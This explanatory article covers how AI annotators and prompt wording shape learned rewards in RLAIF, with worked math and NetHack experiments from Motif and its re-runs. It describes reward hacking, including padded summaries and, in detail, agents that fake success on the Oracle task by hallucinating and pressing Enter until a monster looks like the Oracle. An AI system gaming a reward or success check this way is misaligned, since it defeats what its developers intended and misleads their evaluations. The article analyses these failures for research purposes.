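# How the choice of AI annotator and the wording of its prompt affect learned rewards and the agents trained on them

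## How a language model's judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains an AI system on the judgements of a language model. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number that grades the result (the reward), and adjusts to earn more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful answer, so researchers have a rater compare two results and pick the better one. In RLAIF the rater is a language model, called the annotator. The annotation prompt is the text that specifies what the annotator should compare, by what criteria and in what answer format. The system being trained is called the policy, and it may be a game-playing agent, a robot controller or another language model.

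The use of a language model's judgements as a reward grew out of work with human raters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, fitted a reward to their choices, and trained agents on that reward without access to the true score. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. Human labels are expensive, and in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. They credit the first use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), which combined human and AI preferences.

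By 2026 the technique had taken several forms. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version September 2026) covers AI feedback, language models built specifically for judging, and rubrics, which it describes as prompt-specific AI feedback. It also treats the balance between AI and human data as a separate topic, so AI data has not simply replaced human data. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train on the result. Comparisons matter most for style and for preferences that are hard to measure.

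### From a pair of outputs to a trained policy

The annotator compares either two answers to one request, written by the policy or an earlier copy of it, or two short clips that a researcher cuts from an agent's play. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, the annotation prompt has four parts: a preamble that sets out the task, optional worked examples, the pair itself, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=", which the annotator completes with a 1 or a 2. The preamble can be a simple question about which answer is better, or it can resemble the detailed instructions that human raters get. The prompt can also call for reasoning first. The annotator then writes out a comparison and gives its verdict in response to a second query that includes this text.

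A language model computes a probability for every token (word or piece of a word) that might come next. Lee and colleagues take the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one. The resulting pair, for instance 0.6 and 0.4, is called a soft preference label. A hard label would instead give 1 to the more probable item and 0 to the other. A tie gives each item 0.5.

Position bias is an annotator's tendency to prefer an item because it appears first or second. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the two probabilities. If the annotator gives A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label for A becomes 0.55. If an annotator always picks the first item regardless of content, averaging gives 0.5 on every pair, which removes the false preference but still doesn't show which item is better.

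The labels go to a reward model, a network that gives each item a single number. The standard link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

Q = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two items, exp is the exponential function, and Q is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A to B. For a stretch of play, r(A) is the sum of the rewards of its single steps. For a language model, r(A) scores an answer together with the request that it answers. Only the gap between the scores matters, since the formula rearranges to

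r(A) − r(B) = ln(Q / (1 − Q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Equal scores mean Q = 0.5, a gap of 1 means about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95.

To fit the scores, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −[m ln Q + (1 − m) ln(1 − Q)]

The label m is 1 if the annotator prefers A, 0 if it prefers B, 0.5 for a tie, and anything in between for a soft label. Christiano and colleagues already treated ties this way and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. *PrefMoE* (2026), a paper on reward learning from preferences, uses the same coding.

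For a single pair, the loss is smallest when Q equals m. The best reward gap is therefore 0.41 for a soft label of 0.6 and zero for a tie. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only contrary labels on similar pairs, or limits on the network, restrain that growth. A weakness of soft labels is that they carry over the annotator's confidence even when it is unjustified. If an annotator assigns 0.95 when 0.6 would be fair, the right item still gets the higher reward, but the gap is 2.94 instead of 0.41.

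Adding the same constant to every score does not change the differences between scores, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the objective usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

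In this pipeline, the annotator and its prompt affect the policy only through the label m. A researcher can therefore change the annotator or the prompt, keep the pairs, reward model and training algorithm fixed, and attribute any change in the policy to the labels. This is harder when the researcher collects new pairs from the policy during training, because early differences in labels then change which pairs the annotator sees later.

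Some systems leave out the reward model and have the annotator score each output during training, which is called a direct AI reward. Lee and colleagues prompt the annotator for a grade from 1 to 10, weight each possible grade by the probability the annotator gives it, and rescale the average to lie between −1 and 1. A reward model learns from outputs of the initial policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. The annotator avoids this problem without retraining. But the wording of the prompt then affects every training step, and the developer has to pay for an annotator call on every output.

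### Random errors shrink the reward

Annotators make mistakes, and the simplest assumption is that each label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the pair. Let P be the probability that an error-free annotator prefers A, and e the chance that a label flips. A recorded preference for A then arises in two ways: A was the true choice and the label survived, with probability P(1 − e), or B was the true choice and the label flipped, with probability (1 − P)e. The sum is

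observed probability = (1 − 2e)P + e.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. The algebra also applies to a Bradley-Terry reward model that can match the observed probabilities.

Take P = 0.9 and e = 0.2. The observed probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. A reward model trained on error-free labels would learn a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, between A and B. With the flawed labels it learns a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05, which is less than half as large but still ranks A above B. Whenever e is below 0.5, the observed probability is on the same side of one half as the true one, and at e = 0.5 the labels contain no information.

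| True probability P | Observed at e = 0.2 | Gap from error-free labels | Gap from flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When one label in five is wrong, the observed probability can't exceed 0.8, which caps the gap at about 1.39. Large gaps therefore lose most of their size, while small ones keep more than half. As a result, random errors blur the difference between a good output and an excellent one more than the difference between two middling ones.

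Random errors can even change the order of items that the annotator never compared directly. Suppose four outputs have true scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and the data contain only the pairs 5–0, 4–2 and 2–0. With e = 0.2, the reward model learns a gap of 1.36 from the first pair and 0.99 from each of the others. Measured from the worst output, the output with true score 4 therefore ends up at 1.97 and the best one at 1.36, even though every compared pair keeps its order. The example is contrived, and a richer set of comparisons would counteract the reversal, but random noise is only guaranteed to preserve the order of pairs that were compared directly.

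Estimates of annotation noise in real data differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts most of it between 5% and 20%. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found 20% to 40%, among both human and AI annotators. Neither range shows that the errors are random, and much of what is counted as noise may be honest disagreement over close calls.

If the errors are random, more data and better loss functions help. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) subtract the expected contribution of flipped labels from the loss. For a simplified class of policies, they prove a limit on the remaining error that grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and falls with the square root of the number of labels. Matching the limit for perfect labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many labels at an error rate of 0.2, and 25 times as many at 0.4. The correction needs a value for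 e, which in practice has to be found by trial and error on held-out data. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had used a simpler correction in their reward model, assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This amounts to e = 0.05, since half of the random answers are right by chance.

At its most deterministic setting, a language model gives the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, so asking again doesn't average out its errors. Those errors can still behave like random ones if they are unrelated to any feature of the outputs that the reward model can detect. They then average out across many similar pairs.

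### Systematic errors can reverse it

An annotator that favours longer text might compare two summaries of the same article, a short, accurate one that deserves a score of 1 and a long, padded one that deserves 0. An unbiased annotator would prefer the short summary with probability 0.73. If this annotator adds 1.5 points for the extra length, the padded summary leads by 0.5, and the probability of preferring the short one falls to 0.38.

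Collecting more labels in a sense makes the problem worse, because the reward model learns the wrong order more reliably. On pairs like this one, the share of labels favouring the short summary will typically be within about five percentage points of 38% with 100 labels, and within about half a point with 10,000. The correction for random flips doesn't help either, because it assumes the same error rate for all pairs, and here the errors fall on exactly the pairs in which the better text is shorter.

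In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) discuss human raters who work under strain. They argue that independent deviations centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains and can enter the learned reward, even if the raters work independently. Their paper offers a hypothesis about strain and a plan for testing it, but no measured effect so far. The statistical argument does not depend on that hypothesis, and it applies more strongly to AI feedback. A pool of human raters has at least some variety, but when one model with one prompt labels the whole dataset, there are no labels from other raters to offset its biases.

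Whether AI annotators are more or less biased than people is debatable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace chatbots' habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs to human labels that favour agreement, which they take as support for using feedback from explicit rules or models. Lee and colleagues warn that an off-the-shelf model may pass its own biases on to the labels, and that training may then amplify them. Both can be right, because changing the annotator can remove one bias and introduce another. Changing the prompt can do the same, since a preamble that asks for "coverage" may well lead the annotator to favour longer responses, and asking for brevity instead may lead it to favour responses that leave things out.

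Position bias can cause random or systematic errors, depending on how the items are ordered. If the experimenter shuffles the items, a preference for the first one affects good and bad items alike and works much like randomly flipping the judgements. If the newer policy's output always comes first, the same preference gives that policy a steady bonus.

Label agreement, the usual measure of label quality, is the share of AI labels that match a reference, normally human labels. It does not distinguish systematic errors from random ones. If the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, an annotator that always picks the longer answer reaches 70% agreement. An annotator that judges perfectly but has 30% of its labels flipped at random also averages 70%. The randomly flipped labels yield a weaker reward that still favours better answers, whereas the labels based on length yield a reward for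 length.

Agreement also ignores how strong a preference is, because it is computed after rounding the soft labels, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The reward model is trained on the unrounded labels. Shapira and colleagues show that when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between two groups of answers follows the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over pairs that compare the two groups, where P is the probability of preferring the answer from the first group. They also show that a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. For example, if an annotator favours the longer answer with probability 0.55 in 90% of pairs and 0.01 in the other 10%, the average is about −0.28, and the learned reward favours shorter answers even though the annotator usually prefers longer ones.

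### Why training can enlarge a small difference

A padded summary with a lead of half a point may not sound like much of a problem. What the policy makes of that lead depends on how hard training pushes. The standard objective for language models is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of the starting policy. The number β sets the price of moving. Chowdhury and colleagues give the known solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. For two types of output this means

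new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β).

The effect of the reward gap is exponential, and a small β magnifies it further. If the starting policy writes padded summaries 1% of the time and their reward is 0.5 higher, their share rises to 1.6% with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 148 and the share reaches 60%. With β = 0.05, the value that Lee and colleagues use in a slightly different formula, it passes 99%. These figures assume ideal optimisation, and a real training run may stop well short of them, though it moves in the same direction.

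Picking the highest-scoring of several samples has a similar effect. If 10% of a policy's answers are padded and each scores even slightly higher than every concise one, the top answer out of 16 will be padded 81% of the time. Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect on prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief. Selecting from more samples made agreement more common where public reward models scored agreement above correction on average, and less common where they scored correction higher.

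Amplification cannot raise the odds of an output that the starting policy never produces, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The same biased labels may therefore ruin one policy and barely affect another, depending on what each tends to write or do before training.

The exponential is also why a reward shrunk by random errors can still train a good policy. At β = 0.1, reward gaps of 2.20 and 1.05 both make the policy almost certain to choose the better answer. Size matters more when the experimenter combines the learned reward with another, such as a game's own score, because the other reward may then outweigh the weakened one. Rescaling rewards to a fixed spread restores part of the lost size, but it cannot undo the uneven compression of large gaps or correct a reversed order.

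Reward hacking occurs when a policy collects the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a policy may pad its outputs when the annotator favours longer ones. Reward hacking can also arise after labelling, when the policy produces outputs unlike any in the training pairs and the reward model overrates them. The KL penalty limits both kinds by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it also limits real improvement. It does not prevent every case. Lee and colleagues found that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking, and they used a program to remove these before showing the summaries to human judges.

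## NetHack agents: changing the size of the annotator

NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon level by level, fights monsters, collects gold and equipment, and has to start over after dying. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent cannot memorise a route. Researchers use the NetHack Learning Environment, software that lets an agent play the game and defines tasks for it. Some of these tasks give so little reward that an agent can hardly learn from them. For example, an agent that receives 50 points for reaching the fourth dungeon level and nothing before that may never get there.

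In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added an "intrinsic" reward, derived from a language model's preferences, to the "extrinsic" reward that comes from the game. They also repeated the labelling with smaller models, so their experiments show directly how the annotator's size affects the trained agent.

### From game messages to a reward

NetHack displays a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "It's solid stone.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. Motif gives its annotator only these messages, not the map or the state of the player's character. To collect them, Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard agent on the game score for a billion steps with each of ten random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training). They saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, so the collection includes both clumsy and competent play. It holds about 10 million observations,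 from which they drew 500,000 pairs.

The main annotator was the chat version of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The annotation prompt instructed the model to summarise background knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages, and then choose the first, the second or neither. The default prompt also mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as ways to raise the score. A program searched each answer for a choice, queried the model once more if it found none, and dropped the pair if the second answer had none either. About 90% of queries produced a usable answer. When the two messages were identical, as in 5% to 10% of pairs, the program recorded a tie without querying the model.

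The reward model is a small network that reads a message character by character. Klissarov and colleagues fitted it with the Bradley-Terry loss on 80% of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agents received a weighted sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, or in some experiments the intrinsic reward alone.

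With labels from the 70B model, agents that never received the game score as a reward scored higher than agents trained on it. On the Oracle task, which asks the agent to find a character who lives deep in the dungeon, agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without recordings of expert play.

### Two filters on the reward

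The agent does not receive the reward model's output directly. Klissarov and colleagues first rescale it, much as Christiano and colleagues did, and then apply two filters:

intrinsic reward = r / N³ if r is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise.

Here r is the rescaled reward for a message, and N counts how often that message has occurred in the current game.

The median filter sets the lower half of the reward scale to zero, so the agent is unaffected if the annotator can't tell a bad event from a terrible one. But the agent also gets no penalty for messages that the annotator rightly ranked last, such as those about kicking the player's own kitten. Klissarov and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for less noise. The filter doesn't correct errors that lift a worthless message into the upper half. For instance, the researchers noticed that the annotator tended to prefer longer messages,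 and a long message that passes the median for that reason keeps its reward.

The count filter limits how much reward an agent can gain from any one message. If the first occurrence earns the full reward, the second earns an eighth of it and the third a twenty-seventh. Even endless repeats add up to only about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this limit, a single overrated message could ruin a policy if the agent could keep triggering it. However, the limit applies to exact wordings. A message about finding two gold pieces and one about finding four count separately, so an agent can still collect reward repeatedly from an overrated kind of event if its messages vary in wording.

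On the score task, Motif worked over a wide range of settings for both filters, but it failed when the researchers switched the count filter off. The annotator favoured messages about weapons and armour, and the agent got stuck in endless loops trying to use these items because it had no commands for doing so. These preferences weren't really labelling errors, since they would be sensible for a human player. The count filter is therefore also useful when the annotator's judgements are good but the agent can't act on them.

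### Larger Llama 2 models gave better agents

Klissarov and colleagues had Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters label the same 500,000 pairs. They then trained agents to reach the third dungeon level, using each set of labels together with the extrinsic reward. Agents succeeded more often when the annotator was larger. The results appear in a chart without a table of values, so the order of the three models is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

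Agents trained with the 70B model's labels succeeded at the Oracle task much more consistently than those trained with labels from either smaller model. This result is harder to interpret because, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells, Motif's agents had passed the test by hallucinating an Oracle next to them. A higher success rate may therefore mean that the agent was better at cheating. Agents trained with larger models' labels also did better at reaching the third level, which is a more straightforward measure of ability.

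Neither result shows what was wrong with the smaller models' labels. Klissarov and colleagues do not report how often the three annotators agreed, or how accurate each was on pairs with an obvious answer. They report ten training runs for their main results and five for a later experiment on steering agents, but do not say how many they used to compare annotator sizes.

### A re-run with Llama 3.1 found no clear difference

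In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) reran Motif's official code with two newer annotators, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. They saw no significant difference between the resulting agents on either the score task or the Oracle task. They concluded that the 8B model was good enough to judge messages in these tasks and used it for the rest of their work.

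| | Motif | Re-run by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Llama 2 chat: 7B, 13B, 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct: 8B, 70B |
| Tasks | Third dungeon level; Oracle | Game score; Oracle |
| Added commands | Eating | Eating, drinking potions, casting spells, improving skills |
| Runs per annotator | Not stated | 5 |
| Result | Larger annotators gave better agents | No significant difference |

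The two experiments share only the Oracle task. On the score task, the agent can also learn from the score itself, so the annotator should matter less there. Neither team compared Llama 3.1 8B with 70B on reaching the third level, where Klissarov and colleagues had found their clearest effect.

Another reason for caution is that Zheng and colleagues used only five runs per annotator, which they present as averaged learning curves with shading for standard errors. With so few runs, a difference is significant in a standard t-test only if it exceeds about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. If success rates on the Oracle task had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for example, the averages would have to differ by 29 points. The average in the original Motif experiments was about 30%, so a smaller annotator could have lost almost all of the benefit without the difference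 being significant. The re-run therefore can't establish that the two annotators are equally good, but it does make a difference as large and consistent as the one with Llama 2 less likely.

If the contrast is real, the simplest explanation is a threshold of game knowledge. The annotator would have to know that stairs lead to progress and that walking into a wall doesn't, but further knowledge of NetHack would add little, at least on the early levels where these agents spend their time. Klissarov and colleagues found large differences in what models know about the game. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older Google model, described it as a first-person shooter, while Llama 2 70B gave a detailed and mostly correct account. Llama 3.1 8B is from a later generation than Llama 2 7B and may know enough where the older model didn't, but neither team measured the annotators' knowledge of the game in a way that would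 settle this.

Other results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that the threshold is low. They built a reward without a language model by adding up standard numerical representations of the words in a message and measuring how similar the sum was to that of a written goal. With the count filter in place, this reward closely tracked or matched Motif on their tasks. It failed on two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. Both produced nearly the same behaviour, presumably because the goals share most of their words. A language model annotator did distinguish them. The tasks in the size comparison may therefore have been too easy to show what a better annotator can do.

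This makes the weak results with Llama 2 7B and 13B more puzzling. If word similarity is nearly enough, a 13-billion-parameter chat model should also be good enough. The game settings could be part of the explanation. Zheng and colleagues took theirs from *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Motif that gives the agent more commands. With these, the agent can use more of the items that the annotator recommends. Some potions in NetHack also cause hallucinations, so an agent that drinks potions at random has another way to cheat on the Oracle task, whichever model supplied the labels. Training Llama 2 7B agents in the newer settings, or Llama 3.1 8B agents in the old ones, would separate the effect of the annotator from that of the game, but neither paper includes such a run.

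Both model families are old, and Motif now serves mainly as a baseline, as in the comparison of planning methods in *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026). The closest recent evidence on the threshold comes from outside NetHack. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information in a graph, with a language model scoring the relevance of the paths it retrieves. Replacing the 24B annotator with an 8B one lowered the agent's results below those of an existing baseline, while moving up to 128B brought only a marginal gain. The 8B model also gave the most generous scores of the three, and the researchers suspect that an agent can exploit such optimistic errors. A threshold would produce this pattern, but here a recent 8B model fell below it.

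Making an annotator larger doesn't always bring it over the threshold. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the annotators had to compare two paths through a small grid. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all did poorly, mainly because they could not reliably count how often each path touched the goal. GPT-4.1, which answered with the help of a short Python program, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 also differs from the Qwen models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python. But because the Qwen models failed mainly at counting, it is plausible that counting with a program helped.

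An annotator can also fail because its input lacks information. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov and colleagues wanted separate rewards for skills such as going up, going down and trading with shopkeepers. Messages alone did not give the annotator, Llama 3.1 70B, enough context for this, so they added the character's experience and dungeon level and showed it what had changed over the previous 100 steps. A larger model would not have fixed the problem, because no annotator can infer the dungeon level from a message that doesn't mention it. The paper's experiment on model size varies only the model that writes code for combining the skills, not the annotator.

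### How many labels the agent needs

If a small annotator is good enough, a developer can use the saved compute to produce more labels, but in NetHack the extra labels brought little benefit. Zheng and colleagues found this with ONI, which they built to replace Motif's fixed dataset. ONI labels messages while the agent trains, so it needs no earlier agent to collect them. The game runs far faster than the annotator can label messages. Over two billion steps, or 19 to 20 hours, Llama 3.1 8B on one A100 graphics processor labelled about 810,000 messages, roughly one for every 2,500 steps.

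ONI comes in three versions. In the retrieval version, the annotator labels individual messages as helpful or not, the labels are stored in a table, and messages that are not in the table get no reward. The classification version trains a network on the same labels, so it can also reward messages that resemble the labelled ones. The ranking version compares pairs of messages, as Motif does. Classification matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well, and ranking was not significantly better than classification. For these early levels, the agent seems to need little more than a rough division into good and bad messages, which is probably another reason why the 8B annotator sufficed.

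When Zheng and colleagues gave the annotator four graphics processors instead of one, performance on the score and Oracle tasks did not change significantly. According to their chart's caption, this only doubled the number of labels, so it is a weaker test of label quantity than the fourfold increase in hardware suggests. They also tried keeping only 10% or 1% of the labels. At 1%, which would be about 8,000 labels at the usual labelling speed, the retrieval version got much worse, while the classification version performed about as well as before. With a table of 8,000 messages, the retrieval version leaves most other messages without a reward, but the classification version's network can learn from "You kill the newt!" that killing a gecko is probably good too.

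Klissarov and colleagues had earlier reduced Motif's dataset by removing pairs from the best games, or from both the best and the worst. Performance fell only slightly as the dataset shrank to about 100,000 pairs, but collapsed at a few tens of thousands. ONI's success with far fewer labels may not contradict this result. Klissarov and colleagues' cuts also removed whole kinds of play, whereas Zheng and colleagues reduced their labels evenly. ONI's classification version also avoids labelling the same message twice, which makes each label more informative.

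Removing duplicates had the opposite effect on the ranking version. When Zheng and colleagues stored each message only once before drawing pairs, the agent failed to learn. The list levelled off at about 70,000 different messages, each equally likely to be drawn, so the blank message, which the agent sees all the time, appeared in only about one pair in 35,000. They suspect that the reward model never learned a reliable value for it and for other common messages. This could do further harm in ONI, because the ranking version sets its cut-off at the average reward over the agent's recent experience. A wrong value for the most common message moves the cut-off for all the others.

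The smaller Llama 2 models may have given a usable verdict less often than the 70B model, leaving fewer labelled pairs, but this probably doesn't explain their worse results. If 100,000 pairs are nearly as good as 500,000, an annotator could leave four out of five pairs unanswered before the shortage became serious, unless the missing pairs were mostly of one kind. Much the same applies to random errors. By the rule from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 500,000 labels with about 28% flipped at random carry roughly as much information as 100,000 correct ones. This is only a rough guide, since the rule comes from a simpler setting and the cuts to Motif's data weren't random. Still, the 7B and 13B models would have needed many random errors to do so much worse for that reason alone. Systematic errors are the more likely cause, and the two filters would not reliably remove them.

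## NetHack agents: rewording the annotation prompt

Klissarov and colleagues also had the same annotator, Llama 2 70B, relabel the same 500,000 pairs of messages with different prompts. Most of the new prompts asked for something new, such as a preference for gold. One only reworded the original request slightly, but it changed the agents' whole strategy on the Oracle task.

### Two versions of one request

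Both prompts give the annotator the same steps and the same goal sentence, which tells it to prefer agents that maximise the score. Klissarov and colleagues describe the reworded prompt as semantically very similar to the default, but a comparison with the full default prompt in the appendix of Zheng and colleagues shows that it isn't a pure paraphrase.

| | Default prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
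| Name for the items | "descriptions" | "messages" |
| Analysis | The "semantics" of each item, with a reminder that items may be empty | The "meaning and obvious effect" of each item, with no such reminder |
| Uncertainty | Not mentioned | The annotator must comment on it |
| Place of the goal sentence | Before the request for an analysis | After it, just before the request for a verdict |
| Verdict | Which item is most likely to "make some progress towards the goal" | Which item is most likely to "show improvement with respect to the goal" |
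| Choosing neither | Always allowed | Allowed under high uncertainty |
| Answer format | Given | Given, with an order to comply with it |

Several of these changes could affect the labels. A message about a locked door may suggest future progress without showing any improvement. The annotator may declare more ties because it has to comment on its uncertainty, or fewer because the reworded prompt reserves ties for doubtful cases. The researchers made all the changes at once, so their experiment can't show which one mattered.

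They also don't report how many labels changed, though this would be easy to find out because Klissarov and colleagues have published the labels from both prompts. If 1% of the labels differ, the agents are extremely sensitive to small changes in the reward. If 20% differ, the annotator itself is sensitive to wording, and the change in the agents is less surprising.

The team had already seen that some prompts led the annotator to invent events that the messages didn't mention. They reduced this with a system prompt (a general instruction that precedes the task) that described the annotator as a helpful and honest judge of NetHack play.

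### How agents cheated on the Oracle task

The Oracle lives at a random place between the fifth and ninth dungeon levels, according to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), the paper that introduced the software. To get there, an agent normally has to survive several levels of increasingly dangerous monsters. In the Motif experiments, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing along the way.

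D'Oro, who led the project with Klissarov, compared three kinds of agents in a post titled *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. Wireheading means that an agent tampers with its own senses or reward signal instead of doing the task. Agents trained only on the game's reward never found the Oracle and learned nothing useful. Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward played sensibly but never found the Oracle either. Agents trained on the sum of the two succeeded about 30% of the time.

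The researchers saw that these successful agents almost never went past the first level. An agent would survive there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees each monster as a randomly chosen creature. The agent then stood next to a monster without attacking it until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The software only checks whether the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent, so it counted this as a success.

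A LessWrong commenter on *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* doubted that the trick could work so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so the agent would have to spend around 137 turns beside one for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character is unlikely to live that long. One of the project's leaders looked into it and found that agents could avoid this danger by pressing Enter, which changes the hallucinated appearance without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. If all 385 types are equally likely, about 270 presses give an even chance of success and about 1,150 give a 95% chance.

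The annotator only compared pairs of messages, so it did not suggest any of this. But its labels probably helped the agents learn the skills they needed. Under the default prompt, the most preferred messages included several about killing monsters and two that offered the agent a corpse to eat.

Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition". Two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unwanted behaviour when an agent optimises their sum. D'Oro suspects the same could happen with chatbots, because developers often train them on several rewards that may conflict.

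The term describes the outcome well, but it understates the flaw in the game's reward, which from the start depended on the Oracle's symbol rather than on the Oracle itself. Agents trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because they were too weak to exploit the flaw, and adding the intrinsic reward made them strong enough. Other ways of making an agent stronger, such as training on recordings of expert play, might have exposed the same flaw. If so, the danger comes less from combining rewards than from giving a more capable agent a reward that was safe only because weaker agents could not exploit it.

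### What the reworded prompt changed

With labels from the reworded prompt, agents trained on both rewards learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle, as the task's designers had intended, instead of using the hallucination trick.

On the score task, Klissarov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two prompts, whether agents trained on both rewards or on the intrinsic reward alone. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone had no other guidance, so their scores should have differed if one prompt had produced a much better reward for playing NetHack in general. The change on the Oracle task therefore needs a more specific explanation.

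The wording may not explain the Oracle result at all. The annotator sampled its answers with a little randomness, so labelling the 500,000 pairs again with the default prompt would also have changed some labels. The published data contain only one set of labels from the 70B model for each prompt, and repeated training runs on that set measure the effect of chance in training but not in labelling. Agents trained on a second set of labels from the default prompt might also have gone downstairs. In that case, the Oracle result would be evidence that the agents are fragile, but not that the wording of the prompt was responsible.

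### Does a narrow goal explain the difference?

To explain the contrast, Klissarov and colleagues suggest that an agent's performance is robust to changes in the prompt when a wide range of behaviour can achieve the task. Many different behaviours can earn a good score, but the Oracle task has a narrow definition of success.

In a narrow task, a small change in the intrinsic reward could have a large effect on an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can earn a game reward of 10 by either of two routes, and the intrinsic reward adds 0.5 for the first route and 0.4 for the second. The totals are 10.5 and 10.4, so an agent that maximises its reward always takes the first route. If a new wording swaps the two intrinsic rewards, the agent always takes the second, even though the totals differ by only 0.1, or about 1%. The agent still earns 10.5, so a developer who looked only at the total reward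 would not notice the change.

On a smooth task with one best solution, a small change does much less. Suppose the agent chooses the share of its time, x, that it spends fighting, and the game reward is

10 − (k/2)(x − 0.5)².

An even split between fighting and exploring earns the most game reward, and k determines how quickly that reward falls on either side. The best share becomes 0.5 + 0.1/k if the intrinsic reward adds 0.1x, or 0.5 − 0.1/k if it subtracts 0.1x. With k = 20, switching from one to the other moves the best share from 0.505 to 0.495, and in either case the agent loses only 0.00025 of its game reward compared with the even split.

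But an open-ended game may be closer to the same formula with a small k, because many styles of play earn nearly the same score. With k = 0.1, the change in the intrinsic reward makes the agent switch from always fighting to never fighting, but its game reward is 9.99 in both cases.

This matters for the NetHack evidence because Klissarov and colleagues compared the two prompts by behaviour on the Oracle task but by points on the score task. They call the score a one-dimensional measure, and their data on pets show how much behaviour it can miss. Every character starts the game with a pet. Agents trained on the game's score killed it 99.4% of the time, since this earns points and stops the pet from taking kills the agent could have made. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward scored higher and killed the pet 33.4% of the time, with a large spread (±25 points). The researchers don't report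 such figures for the default and reworded prompts, so the rewording may also have changed how agents played on the score task.

The example with two routes also makes the switch look easier than it was in the experiment. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the Oracle reward of 50 by 10 and the intrinsic reward by 0.1. Finding the Oracle therefore earned 500, while a message one standard deviation above the average earned 0.1 the first time it appeared. If one route succeeded one percentage point more often than the other, its expected reward would be higher by 5, as much as 50 such messages. A small preference in the labels would be unlikely to determine which route an agent chose after it had tried both many times.

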